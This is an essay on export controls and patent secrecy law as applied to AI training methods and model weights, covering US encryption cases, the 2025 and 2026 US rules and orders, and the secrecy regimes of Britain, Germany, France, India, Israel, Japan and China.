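The exclusion was less secure in the 1970s. The ITAR exempted published data, but a footnote made anyone who wanted to publish responsible for getting government approval. If the footnote required a licence, authors could not rely on the exemption until officials had allowed publication. Joseph Meyer had this requirement in mind when he wrote to the IEEE.

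The Justice Department's May 1978 opinion against these rules objected largely to their procedures. Officials could refuse permission under vague standards, the author had no right to a prompt decision by a judge, and the government did not have to prove that publication would cause harm. The Supreme Court had required such safeguards for film censorship in 1965, and the department's lawyers saw no reason to give scientists less protection than film distributors. But their opinion did not bind any court. The State Department dropped the footnote in 1984.

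Encryption software remained on the Munitions List into the 1990s, and officials treated it more like a machine than a publication. In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department about exporting Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which has pages of source code at the back. The department let him export the book but not a diskette with the same code. Karn sued, and a federal judge ruled for the government in 1996. Officials had a practical reason for the distinction, since a foreign buyer could run the code on the diskette at once. But a determined foreign reader could type or scan the code from the book, so the control delayed such a reader by perhaps a few days.

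Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with an explanatory paper. The State Department classified both as munitions and did not concede that he could publish the paper until after he sued in 1995. During the case, President Clinton transferred control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) had a broad exclusion for published material, but the government did not extend it to the transferred encryption software. The 2001 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations still contained a warning to exporters that its official questions and answers on publication did not apply to such software.

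In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It held that the export rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and offered no adequate route to a judge. The Justice Department had identified much the same faults 21 years earlier. The full court later agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, so the ruling did not stand as precedent.

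Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the web for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but would need a licence for the electronic version. The trial judge upheld the rules because source code makes a computer do something. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit disagreed and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that a court can consider the code's practical function when deciding how far the government may regulate it.

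Neither case ended with a final ruling on the export rules. In January 2000 the Commerce Department relaxed them to let people post encryption source code if they notified the government. The Ninth Circuit sent Bernstein's case back without a new decision, and the Sixth Circuit sent Junger's back because the rules had changed. The current EAR still treat a printed book of encryption code and an electronic copy differently, though this now rarely stops anyone.

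The two appeal decisions support a fairly strong argument that the government cannot require a licence to publish a paper on AI training or the accompanying source code. The argument is weaker for model weights. The *Bernstein* majority limited its ruling to source code because people can read it, and people do not learn ideas by reading billions of weights. A court might treat weights more like object code, or decide that publishing them is partly expression and partly delivery of a working product.

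### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it dealt with exports of computer chips, but it also created a category on the control list, 4E091, for the weights of advanced AI models.

The control covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need about 12 days at full speed to reach that total. Companies would have needed permission to export such weights to a broad set of countries, although those headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception for most destinations. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, the control could also apply to weights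 produced in a foreign data centre equipped with controlled chips. Fine-tuning the weights there would not have removed them from the controlled category.

The rule did not control openly published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even if they were above the threshold. This made sense as export policy, because there is little point in stopping a foreign company from buying a model when it can download a better one. But it meant that a company could remove the control from its most powerful model by posting the weights online. Doing so could also free other companies' closed models from control, if they were less powerful than the published one.

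The control never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the official in charge told enforcement staff not to apply it. The Commerce Department told the GAO, the investigative agency of Congress, that the announcement only began the process of withdrawing it and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. The weights provision was still there in August 2026, although many accounts treat the rule as repealed on the day of the announcement.

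The department formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that nobody had ever enforced it, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the change removed category 4E091. Unpublished weights in the United States are still subject to the EAR, but without that category they probably need a licence only in the same limited situations as an unpublished training method. The November rule instead controls computing power, requiring a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries.

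### An order against two models

The Commerce Department can also impose controls by letter, without changing the list. On 12 June 2026 it sent such a letter to the AI company Anthropic about two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to provide the models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. HSF Kramer (2026) explains that Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones, so it shut off both models worldwide. The government let a limited group of vetted users return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

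Officials had reportedly worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had regularly used private letters to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but had never used one so broadly. The regulation the department cited concerns military-intelligence users in specified countries, while the order applied to foreigners everywhere.

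The legal difficulty is that Anthropic's customers never received the models. They sent prompts and got answers, while the weights stayed on servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a "release" of technology. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. The government could reply that a rival can collect a model's answers in bulk and train a similar model on them, a practice called distillation. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though engineers can work backwards from it to something like the source code.

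The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exclusion for published software. This would present the government with a dilemma. Either answering a prompt releases the model's technology, in which case a service open to any member of the public has arguably published it, or it releases nothing and there was no deemed export. The government's best answer is probably that the terms of such services usually forbid distillation, so customers do not receive anything "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The price of a subscription would matter less than it once did, because the EAR no longer limits what can be charged for published information. According to COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001), such information used to have to be free or sold at no more than the cost of copying and distributing it.

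Anthropic cooperated with the government rather than sue. Another company, Legion Legaltech, filed suit on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the order.

### The case for closing the gap

Export controls that stop applying once information is published seem to restrict the less dangerous kind of disclosure, because more foreigners can learn from a public website than from a private email. On this argument, if a technology is dangerous enough to control, the government should care most about disclosure that reaches everyone.

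This argument is most persuasive for model weights. Someone who reads a paper on a training method still needs data, computing power and skilled staff, while someone who downloads weights has a finished model. If that model later turns out to help with cyberattacks or weapons, nobody can recall the copies. A new rule could follow the gun exception, which controls files that a machine can use directly but leaves people free to explain how guns work. In 2024 NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, recommended that the government monitor open models and keep the option of restricting some future weights. According to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, officials told AI companies on 4 August 2026 that the government might extend its voluntary reviews of advanced models to open-weight models, which were then exempt.

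### The case for keeping it

Defenders of the exclusion can answer that an export licence is useless once the information is public, even if publishing it did harm. If the government required a licence to email a published patent application to Shanghai, law-abiding Americans would have to apply for one, although engineers in Shanghai could download the application themselves. A useful control would have to apply before the first publication, which would make it a prior restraint and raise the constitutional difficulties that the cryptographers identified.

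Removing the exclusion would also burden researchers heavily. They can now put a paper online, discuss it with foreign students and send it to a foreign journal without checking whether it matches an entry on a control list. Without the exclusion, they would have to check, and although an unlisted method would still need no licence for most countries, posting it on a public website could require one because people in embargoed countries could read it. The United States might lose more than it protected, because its laboratories employ many foreign researchers and learn from work published abroad.

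Supporters of open-weight models also make an economic argument. Microsoft (2026) argues in a letter that these models strengthen competition and extend American technological leadership. It accepts that unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models are a problem, but wants targeted legal and commercial measures instead of sweeping restrictions on techniques such as distillation. Microsoft has a commercial interest in open models because it sells computing services to companies that run them. Its argument also offers little guidance on what to do with a model that is plainly dangerous.

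A narrow rule could meet some of these objections. It might cover only weights that had failed a defined test for dangerous abilities, give the developer a quick hearing before a judge and require the government to prove the danger. The Justice Department suggested similar conditions in 1978. The developer could still publish a paper about the model, so the rule would restrict less speech than the old encryption controls did. The rule would work only if foreign developers did not release equally capable weights.

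Such a rule would hardly affect patent applications, which describe the training method rather than the weights. Courts are most likely to protect that kind of description as speech. Officials could keep the method from foreign readers only by stopping the application from becoming public, which under American law means a secrecy order.

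## Patent secrecy in Britain, Germany, France, India, Israel and Japan

Many other countries can also keep a patent application secret and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. Their laws differ most in how officials find sensitive applications and in what officials must believe about an application before ordering secrecy. Most of these countries require a danger related to defence or foreign powers, but Britain also allows secrecy to protect the public.

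### Britain

The comptroller, who heads the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), issues Britain's secrecy orders, which British law calls directions. Section 22 of the *Patents Act 1977* allows them on two grounds. The national security ground applies if the application contains information of a kind that the Secretary of State has notified to the IPO, and publishing it "might be prejudicial to national security". Until 2005 the statute referred to the defence of the realm, which is narrower. The public safety ground applies if publication might be prejudicial to public safety, and needs no notification from a minister. A public safety direction expires three months after the normal 18-month publication date unless the Secretary of State decides the danger is real.

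Mike Leaning, a senior examiner in the office's security section, described the daily work to patent attorneys in *Secure Patents* (Leaning, 2022). Four examiners take turns checking every application, more than 30,000 a year. That is about 7,500 each, compared with 24,000 for each American screener. If the office imposes a direction, it tells the applicant within six weeks of filing. Examination then continues, but the office can't publish the application or grant a patent.

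The applicant has no right of appeal. Leaning called review by the Ministry of Defence a "surrogate" for one. The Secretary of State must reconsider each case within nine months of filing and at least once a year after that. Unless the invention concerns atomic energy, the ministry may not inspect the application itself during the first 18 months without the applicant's consent. According to the Intellectual Property Office's *National security checks on patent applications*, an applicant who thinks the direction is a mistake should therefore consent at once, using a form that the office sends with the notice.

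If the direction causes hardship, the Secretary of State may, but need not, pay compensation that seems reasonable, with the Treasury's agreement, after considering the invention's merit and usefulness. If a government department uses the invention, the ordinary rules on payment for such use apply once the application is ready for grant. Leaning said hardship payments were "very rare indeed". When someone asked for the totals under freedom of information law, the office replied in *National security patents* (Intellectual Property Office, 2019) that it held no such records and suggested asking the Ministry of Defence. Anyone who breaches a direction faces up to two years in prison, a fine or both.

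The Intellectual Property Office's *Facts and figures 2018* counts 1,468 directions from 2000 to 2018. The annual number peaked at 127 in 2002 and fell to 40 in 2017. Only 24 directions went to private inventors, none of them after 2009. The breakdown isn't entirely reliable, though. For 2017, it attributes 7 of the 40 directions to the defence industry and none to private inventors, but does not account for the other 33.

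The office released 1,211 applications in the same period, including 186 in 2013. Releases then slowed to 50 from 2015 to 2018, while the office issued 210 directions, so the stock of secret applications was growing, as it was in the United States. Some of the oldest directions have lasted more than 80 years. Leaning said applications on uranium enrichment would never be released, and asked attorneys to withdraw and destroy old cases that no longer had commercial value.

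Mathys & Squire's *Filings of secret ‘National Security’ patents increase 36% in a year* (2024) reports 45 national security filings in 2021 and 61 in 2022. The law firm attributes the rise partly to higher defence spending and the war in Ukraine. That may be right, but an increase of 16 applications is small, and 61 is well below the totals of the early 2000s. It is still about one in every 500 applications that the office screens, compared with an American rate of about one in 7,000 in fiscal year 2022. Part of the gap may reflect how many ordinary commercial applications the American office receives from all over the world.

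### The British technology list

Britain publishes a version of its list of sensitive technologies, which makes it more open than the United States. The UK Patent Office's *Technology which may be subject to section 22 of the Patents Act* lists 43 categories across ten pages and was last amended in February 2008. Officials blacked out some entries, mostly on nuclear technology, and the Information Commissioner upheld the redactions, according to *Technology prejudicial to national security or public safety* (Intellectual Property Office, 2008). The full list the screeners use is classified.

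No readable entry names AI, but several could cover an AI invention:

- Computer systems or software "specially adapted for military or intelligence purposes", excluding ordinary commercial computers.
- Guidance systems for missiles and unmanned vehicles.
- Digital filtering that helps an infrared sensor pick out a target from the background.
- Systems for extracting information from encrypted communications.
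- Methods of producing pathogenic micro-organisms.

If the Pittsburgh robot company from the earlier example had filed in Britain, the drone on the last page would have matched the entry on unmanned vehicles. The parcel robot alone probably would not have matched any entry. Leaning stressed that the office looks for defence-related technology, and that an invention doesn't qualify just because an army could use it. This excludes most dual-use inventions.

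Britain goes further than secrecy for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which are illegal there, as is transferring the technology. Leaning warned that even writing a patent specification for a landmine could be a crime, and said the patent office would not process an application for either weapon. This works as a categorical bar and, like the American bar on atomic weapons, is easy to apply because landmines have no legitimate civilian version.

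### Filing abroad from Britain

*Section 23*, the IPO's guidance on the first-filing rule, explains that the rule depends on residence, not nationality. A French engineer living in Leeds must follow it, even if a foreign employer's contract requires filing elsewhere first, but a British citizen who has moved to Toronto does not have to.

Since 2005 the rule has covered only applications that contain military technology or other information whose publication might harm national security or public safety. Before filing such an application abroad, a person must either get written permission or file in Britain and wait six weeks. Everyone else can file first in any country. A breach carries up to two years in prison, but only if the person knew the filing was unlawful or was reckless about it.

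Under the narrower rule, most inventors don't have to ask permission for harmless inventions, unlike in the United States. But they have to judge for themselves whether their invention is sensitive. The published list covers national security, but not inventions that endanger the public in other ways.

### Germany

Under section 50 of the German Patent Act (English translation for the Federal Ministry of Justice), the patent office must forbid publication of an invention that is a state secret, as the criminal code defines it. The office's guide *Patente und Gebrauchsmuster für Staatsgeheimnisse* (DPMA, 2017) defines a state secret as a fact, object or piece of knowledge that only a limited group of people can access, and that must be kept from a foreign power to avert the danger of a serious disadvantage to Germany's external security.

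Each part of this definition limits the power. An invention already published in a journal is not a state secret, because it is no longer confined to a limited group. A danger from criminals or accidents doesn't count unless it also affects external security. The disadvantage must also be serious, whereas the British comptroller needs to find only that publication might do harm.

The German patent office sends its security unit, Office 99, only the applications in certain classes of the International Patent Classification, which patent offices use to sort inventions by subject. Office 99 then sifts out the harmless ones in several steps with other authorities. The patent office names four fields where state secrets mainly occur: weapons, nuclear technology, cryptology, and secure documents such as banknotes and identity cards. AI is not among them. A new training method would reach Office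 99 only if its class was on the patent office's list, regardless of what a reader might have noticed in the text.

The examining section makes the secrecy order after consulting the Ministry of Defence and hearing the applicant. It has four months from filing to do so, and can extend this by two months. If no order arrives in that time, an applicant who doubts that the invention needs secrecy may assume that it doesn't. The office reviews each order every year.

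Unlike Britain and the United States, Germany can grant a patent while the invention is still secret. It enters the patent in a separate register that the public can't freely inspect. The owner can then claim compensation, but under strict conditions:

- The owner must have held back from using the invention for peaceful purposes because of the order.
- The government pays only for losses that the owner cannot reasonably be expected to bear.
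- Each claim must look back over at least a year.
- The first application must have been in Germany.

When officials decide what is reasonable, they consider how likely secrecy seemed when the owner spent the money. A maker of tank armour would presumably get little, since it should have expected an order. A start-up that had developed a commercial encryption product might get more. If it disagrees with the ministry's offer, it can go to the ordinary courts.

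Applicants need permission to file abroad only if the invention is a state secret. Anyone who files such an invention abroad without permission faces up to five years in prison, more than twice the maximum in the United States or Britain. Leaking the invention in other ways can be an offence under the state secrets provisions of the criminal code.

The handling rules can also cause trouble for someone with no defence business. A patent attorney needs security clearance to work on a secret case. Clearance takes about six months, and the office will not grant it to an attorney without an actual case. A small company could therefore receive a secrecy order before its own attorney is cleared to handle it, and would have to find another attorney.

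### France

France restricts every new patent application by default, whatever its subject. Under article L612-9 of its Intellectual Property Code, nobody may freely disclose or exploit the invention without government authorisation. The ban ends automatically five months after filing, and officials can lift it sooner.

During those months, representatives of the defence ministry read the applications in confidence at the patent office. If they want an invention to remain secret, the defence minister can have the ban extended for a year at a time, as often as needed. The code doesn't require the minister to believe anything in particular about the invention, so the ministry has more freedom than its British or German counterpart, although it has no obvious reason to use the power on inventions unrelated to defence.

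An inventor whose ban is extended has a right to compensation for the resulting loss. If the two sides can't agree, a court sets the amount in a closed hearing, similar to the procedure the American court in Halpern's case had to work out for itself. A deliberate breach carries a fine of €4,500, and up to five years in prison if it harmed national defence.

The code also requires applicants based in France to file European and international applications through the French office, unless those applications claim priority from an earlier French one. The ministry therefore sees these applications before they leave the country.

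Unlike the American system, the automatic ban stops every applicant from publishing while officials review the invention. The delay is short, but it could matter to AI researchers who want to post a paper the day after they file.

### India

Sections 35 to 42 of India's Patents Act 1970 follow the British statute closely, but use a defence test throughout. The controller of patents can restrict an application if it belongs to a class that the central government has notified as relevant to defence, or if it otherwise seems relevant to defence. The government then decides whether publication would prejudice the defence of India. At any time before grant, it can also ask for secrecy for an application that the controller has not restricted.

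The government must reconsider each direction every six months, twice as often as in countries that set a yearly review. However, section 41 makes secrecy decisions final and bars courts from questioning them. The government may pay an inventor who suffers hardship if it thinks a payment is reasonable.

Section 39, the first-filing rule, affects far more people. Anyone living in India needs written permission to apply for a patent abroad, unless they filed in India at least six weeks earlier and no secrecy direction is in force. The rule covers every subject, so an engineer in Pune who improves a pressure cooker needs permission to file first in London. Britain does not require permission for an engineer in Leeds to file the same invention first in Mumbai.

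The patent office normally answers a request within 21 days. If the invention concerns defence or atomic energy, the office first needs the central government's consent, and the 21 days start only when the consent arrives.

The penalties are severe for what may be an oversight. Under section 40, the Indian application counts as abandoned, and the office or a court can revoke a patent already granted. Section 118 adds up to two years in prison, a fine or both. India has no equivalent of the American retroactive licence, which saved the scouring-pad patent six years after the unlicensed filing. A company with engineers in Bengaluru therefore has to find out where its inventors live before it files anything. The Act doesn't define residence, so it can be hard to tell whether an engineer who divides the year between Bengaluru and California is a resident.

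### Israel

Under Israel's Patents Law of 1967, the defence minister can order the patent office to stop or delay work on an application, and can forbid or restrict publication of the invention, when the defence of the state requires it. The minister consults the justice minister first. The law has separate provisions for nuclear inventions.

Israel restricts filing abroad for weapons, other inventions of military value and nuclear inventions. To file one of these abroad, inventors must either get the defence minister's permission or file in Israel and wait six months to see whether they receive an order. The restriction binds Israeli citizens, permanent residents and others who owe allegiance to the state. It can therefore apply to an Israeli engineer working in Berlin, whereas the British and Indian rules stop applying to people who move abroad.

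The phrase "military value" is hard for inventors to interpret. In 1987 the US Army briefly had three Israeli researchers' method of proving identity on a smart card made secret, although the method looks commercial. Under Israeli law, the inventors would have had to decide for themselves whether it was military before filing abroad.

### Japan

Japan abolished secret patents in 1948 and had no domestic patent secrecy system for more than 75 years. The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 created one, which started on 1 May 2024. Its drafters tried to tell inventors in advance which technologies it could affect.

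A cabinet order lists 25 technical fields, defined by the same international classification that Germany uses. They include stealth technology, guided weapons, submarines, uranium enrichment and the dispersal of poison gas. Ten of the fields, including rocket engines and underwater drones, have more civilian uses. An application in one of these ten qualifies only in special circumstances, such as when the inventor developed the technology for defence or with certain kinds of government involvement.

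Review then has two stages:

1. The patent office has three months to check whether the application describes an invention in a listed field. If it doesn't, the process ends there.
2. The Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister, examines the applications that the patent office passes on. It asks whether publication would create a serious risk that outsiders could harm the security of the state and its people, and weighs this against the damage that secrecy would do to industry.

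The process must finish within ten months of filing. Before imposing an order, the Cabinet Office tells the applicant which invention the order would cover. The applicant can then avoid the order by withdrawing the application, an option American inventors don't have, but must keep the invention secret in the meantime.

An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. It restricts disclosure of the invention and requires the owner to get permission to use it. The Act provides compensation for losses that would normally result from the order. Unauthorised disclosure carries up to two years in prison or a fine of up to ¥1 million.

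The first-filing rule covers inventions made in Japan in the listed fields. The inventor must file in Japan and wait until the review clears the invention or the ten months pass before filing abroad. Anyone who is unsure can pay the patent office for an advance ruling. Filing abroad unlawfully carries up to a year in prison.

None of the 25 fields covers AI in general. The closest covers unmanned aircraft and autonomous control connected with weapons, which would include software that lets a drone choose its target but not a cheaper way to train a language model. If Japanese officials thought such a training method extremely dangerous, they would have to persuade the cabinet to add a field to the list before they could keep it secret. This extra step is a drawback of telling inventors in advance which fields are covered, and it could be a serious one for a technology that changes every few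 months.

### How allies keep each other's secrets

A British secrecy direction has no legal force in Germany. Without an arrangement between governments, a British defence contractor would have to either leave a secret invention unprotected there or reveal it in a German patent application.

A 1960 agreement among NATO members provides for the mutual safeguarding of secret defence inventions. A contractor whose invention is secret in Britain first asks the British patent office for permission to file in Germany. If the office agrees, the application goes through secure procedures, and the German government keeps it secret for as long as Britain does. Section 50 of the German Patent Act covers inventions that a foreign state keeps secret for defence reasons and has entrusted to the German government.

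The owner gains a filing date in Germany but little else until the secrecy ends. Germany pays no compensation if a foreign state had already made the invention secret, and the NATO agreement lets the receiving country require the owner to waive any claim to compensation for the secrecy it imposes. The reasoning is that the first country caused the loss.

Countries outside NATO need their own agreements. Japan signed one with the United States in 1956, and the two governments agreed on working procedures in 1988. Japan was therefore keeping secret American applications unpublished decades before it could do the same for Japanese inventions.

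The European Patent Office does not handle secret applications. The German office tells applicants never to send a state secret to the European office, because a European body may not learn of one. Britain holds back any European application that is under a secrecy direction. If the direction is still in force 14 months after the first filing date, the European application counts as withdrawn, and the applicant must ask to convert it into separate national applications.

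These agreements protect a particular application rather than the idea behind it. If an engineer in Hamburg independently invents the same thing, the British direction doesn't bind that engineer, and the German office has to decide whether the invention is a state secret under German law. The agreements also concern defence, and nothing in the NATO agreement's title or in section 50 suggests that Germany would have to keep an application secret because Britain thought it endangered the public.

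### Which laws could reach a civilian AI hazard

Suppose an inventor applies to patent an AI tool that finds faults in the control systems of water-treatment plants. The description explains step by step how the tool makes a plant release unsafe water. The tool has no military purpose, and officials worry that extortionists, rather than armies, would use it.

The application falls outside Japan's 25 fields, so the patent office there would probably clear it at the first stage. To keep it secret, India would have to call it relevant to defence, and Israel would have to find that the defence of the state required secrecy. German officials could argue that a hostile state might use the tool to attack German waterworks, but they would be relying on the foreign threat, not on the criminals they were worried about. The French defence minister could extend the automatic ban without meeting any stated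 test, if the ministry thought the matter was within its remit.

The British comptroller could act on the public safety ground immediately. The statute doesn't require an enemy, a military use or an entry on a list. A public safety test covers more than a defence test because it depends only on whether publication might harm people, whoever is responsible. It would cover an AI method for designing a pathogen even if no army would want the pathogen because it would infect the army's own soldiers.

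But the IPO reads the ground narrowly. According to Mewburn Ellis' *Restrictions on the filing of patent applications abroad by United Kingdom residents*, the office says it does not cover inventions that people might use unsafely or that could cause injury by accident. The information has to disclose an "overt threat" to public safety. The water-plant tool would meet this test, but a more efficient training method would not, even if it later helped someone build a dangerous model, because the application itself would disclose no such threat. A method that might produce a system able to escape its developers' control would probably not qualify either, since that danger is closer to an accident.

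The office also almost never uses this ground. Leaning said in 2022 that the office applied it "rarely, if ever", and did not discuss it further. The office's four screeners work from a guide that the Ministry of Defence supplies, and the later review also centres on the ministry, which is not an obvious source of expertise in water treatment or biology. To use the ground for AI, the office would need advice from experts who could recognise a dangerous method, such as those at the government's AI Security Institute.

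There is a good argument against relying more on Britain's "safety of the public" ground. It could cover much legitimate security research, even though publishing a flaw often leads to its repair, and a British applicant can't appeal against a secrecy order. A comptroller who read the phrase broadly could silence the people best placed to fix flaws in systems such as waterworks. The German definition would prevent many such mistakes, but only because it excludes most civilian dangers.

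British ministers could also add a category of AI techniques without asking Parliament, because the national security ground depends on descriptions that the Secretary of State notifies to the office, and the published list allows for additions. Japan's cabinet could similarly add a field by amending its order, but it would have to publish the new field, whereas Britain could keep the precise wording classified.

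| Country | Who decides | Legal test | Time limit | Who must clear a foreign filing | Could it cover a civilian AI hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Comptroller, with review by the Secretary of State | Might harm national security or public safety | Notice within 6 weeks | Residents, for sensitive inventions | Yes, if the text discloses an overt threat |
| Germany | Patent office, after consulting the defence ministry | State secret | 4 months, or 6 if extended | Anyone with a state secret | Only if external security is at risk |
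| France | Defence minister | None stated in the patent provisions | 5 months of automatic secrecy | Applicants based in France, for European and international applications | Possibly, if the defence ministry acts |
| India | Controller and central government | Prejudicial to defence | Any time before grant | Residents, for all inventions | Only with a link to defence |
| Israel | Defence minister | Needed for defence of the state | 6 months' wait before filing abroad | Citizens and residents, for military and nuclear inventions | Only with a link to defence |
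| Japan | Cabinet Office, after patent office screening | Serious security risk, in 25 listed fields | 3 months for screening, 10 in total | Anyone with an invention made in Japan in a listed field | Not unless it falls in a listed field |

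## China's confidentiality examination and national defence patents

China, like Germany, can grant a patent on an invention that stays secret. It has one system for defence inventions and a second for non-defence inventions that affect national security or major state interests. It also has a first-filing rule.

Article 4 of the Patent Law places inventions that need secrecy under special state rules. Under Article 7 of the implementing rules (National Law Review, *Translation of China’s Amended Implementing Regulations of the Patent Law*, 2024), a national defence patent office examines inventions that concern defence, and the civilian patent office, the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), handles the rest as confidential patents.

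### Defence patents

The State Council and the Central Military Commission issued the current regulation on defence patents in 2004, and WIPO hosts an English translation. The regulation covers inventions that need secrecy and that relate to defence or might be important to it. Inventions classified as top secret cannot receive a defence patent, even though these patents are themselves kept secret.

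Inventors can apply directly to the defence office, but only by hand or through a secure channel. The office also regularly sends someone to CNIPA to look through ordinary applications, and it can take over any found to matter to defence if CNIPA consents. It must inform the applicant but does not need the applicant's agreement.

A defence patent lasts 20 years from filing, though the secrecy can last longer. With government approval, the owner can transfer the patent to a Chinese citizen or organisation within China, or license it to a foreign user. The owner may not transfer it to a foreigner, even one living in China.

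The regulation is meant to get secret inventions used. Within three months of granting a patent, the defence office sends copies to the relevant government or military department, which has four months to give its opinion on how to use the invention. The department can then choose organisations to use it. These organisations must sign a contract with the patent owner and pay a fee, which the defence office sets if they can't agree with the owner. If defence research money paid for the invention, the user normally pays only the cost of technical documents, training and further development.

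The state also pays the owner compensation once the defence office issues the patent certificate. If the inventor made the invention as part of their job, the employer must give them at least half. In the United States, by contrast, Constant and Weiss each had to prove their losses from secrecy, and neither received anything. The Chinese rule is more generous in principle, but the defence office decides how much to pay, and the regulation sets no minimum.

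### Confidential patents outside defence

CNIPA can keep an application secret if it affects national security or "significant" state interests other than defence. It must decide promptly and tell the applicant. CNIPA also sets the special procedures for examining these applications and for challenging the resulting patents.

Article 7 does not restrict who can own a confidential patent, so a foreign company's Shanghai subsidiary could presumably hold one. Others need the owner's permission to use the invention, as with an ordinary patent. But Article 7 provides no state compensation and no procedure for finding users. An owner who has no defence customer and can't describe the invention to civilian customers may therefore be worse off than the owner of a defence patent.

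Chinese officials could apply this broad test to the water-treatment attack tool from the previous section without finding the link to defence that Indian officials would need. Its breadth also makes it hard for inventors to predict which civilian inventions officials will keep secret.

### How the confidentiality examination works

Article 19 of the Patent Law requires a confidentiality examination before anyone files a patent application abroad for an invention completed in China. Before a 2008 amendment, the rule bound only Chinese citizens and organisations. According to Purplevine IP's *Exploring The Confidentiality Review Provisions In Chinese Patent Law* (2023), foreign companies avoided it by having the parent company apply for patents on inventions made at their Chinese subsidiaries. The rule now covers any invention made in mainland China, regardless of who applies for the patent.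 It does not cover inventions made in Hong Kong or Macau.

An applicant can request the examination in three ways:

- Before filing anywhere, the applicant sends CNIPA a detailed description of the invention.
- After filing a Chinese application, the applicant makes a request before filing abroad.
- The applicant files an international application with CNIPA, which automatically counts as a request.

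The current time limits date from January 2024. Suppose a company in Shenzhen makes its request on 1 March 2027. If CNIPA thinks the invention may need secrecy, it must notify the company by 1 May and decide by 1 July. In a complicated case, those deadlines become 1 July and 1 September. Even the longest review leaves the company half of its twelve-month priority period if it filed in China on the day of the request. Most reviews are much faster, usually taking one to two weeks according to *China* (Che, 2024), an article by a patent attorney.

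Under the earlier rules, an applicant who had received no notice after four months could file abroad. The current Article 9 sets deadlines for CNIPA but does not provide for missed ones. Since CNIPA has to send a notice only when it suspects a need for secrecy, an applicant could argue that silence means the invention does not need to be kept secret. That argument would be risky to rely on years later, when a competitor is trying to cancel the patent, so a careful applicant would get written clearance. The American rule is safer for applicants because they can file abroad after six months without a secrecy order.

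Clearance covers only what the applicant showed CNIPA. Purplevine IP warns that any additional technical solution in the foreign application counts as unexamined. American courts once applied a similar rule to Gaertner's extra herbicide example, before Congress relaxed the rule.

### The penalty for skipping it

Someone who files abroad without the examination cannot get a Chinese patent on the invention, even if the invention was harmless. CNIPA can refuse the application, or cancel the patent if the omission emerges after grant. Articles 8 and 9 of the implementing rules contain no equivalent of the American retroactive licence.

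Like the American rule, Article 19 does not affect foreign patents. But if a foreign filing reveals a state secret, the people responsible face discipline at work, and prosecution if the leak is a crime.

As in the United States, private challengers help enforce the rule. Anyone can ask CNIPA to cancel a patent, and missing clearance can be easier to prove than a lack of novelty.

### A lifting column and a ten-day trip

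Jiecang, a Chinese manufacturer of linear actuators (motors that push and pull in a straight line), lost a patent this way. It filed a US application for a telescopic lifting column on 20 December 2016 and its first Chinese application on 10 January 2017. In April 2017 it filed the application that became the disputed patent. It never asked for a confidentiality examination.

In November 2021 an individual asked CNIPA to cancel the patent. The challenger used Jiecang's share prospectus and web pages to show that the company did its research in China and had no research company abroad. Jiecang accepted that the Chinese patent and the US application described the same invention, but argued that its first inventor had made it in the United States. Immigration records showed that this inventor had spent ten days there shortly before the US filing.

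CNIPA's review panel did not believe that the company had completed the invention on that trip, because the records proved only that the inventor had travelled. Three of the four inventors were Jiecang employees, and the panel presumed that they had worked in China unless the company proved otherwise. There was also evidence that the fourth had worked there. CNIPA cancelled the whole patent in May 2022, and a court upheld the decision.

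Che calls this the first successful challenge on this ground. She emphasises the panel's view that Jiecang could not have solved the technical problems without production facilities, all of which were in China. She suggests that the outcome might have been different for an invention that needed no production. In an earlier case, CNIPA held that an inventor's home address in China did not by itself show that the invention was completed there.

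### A medical device that survived

Another challenge failed because the inventors had kept good records. A US company had filed an American application for a diagnostic device in December 2012 and later obtained a Chinese patent. A Guangzhou company claimed the device came from a research project in Guangdong Province and so needed a confidentiality examination.

The Supreme People's Court ruled for the American company. According to IP Stars, the court looked for the "substantive content" of the invention, meaning the improvements over earlier technology that solved the technical problem. It normally identifies these improvements from the whole foreign application, not just from the claims, which define the patent owner's legal rights.

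The first inventor identified three improvements. Emails showed that the inventors had thought of all three by the end of June 2010, and passport records suggested that they had not done so in China. The court also considered how companies usually develop medical devices, and concluded that the Guangdong project was bringing an existing invention to market. Testing or improving an invention in China therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the inventors completed it there.

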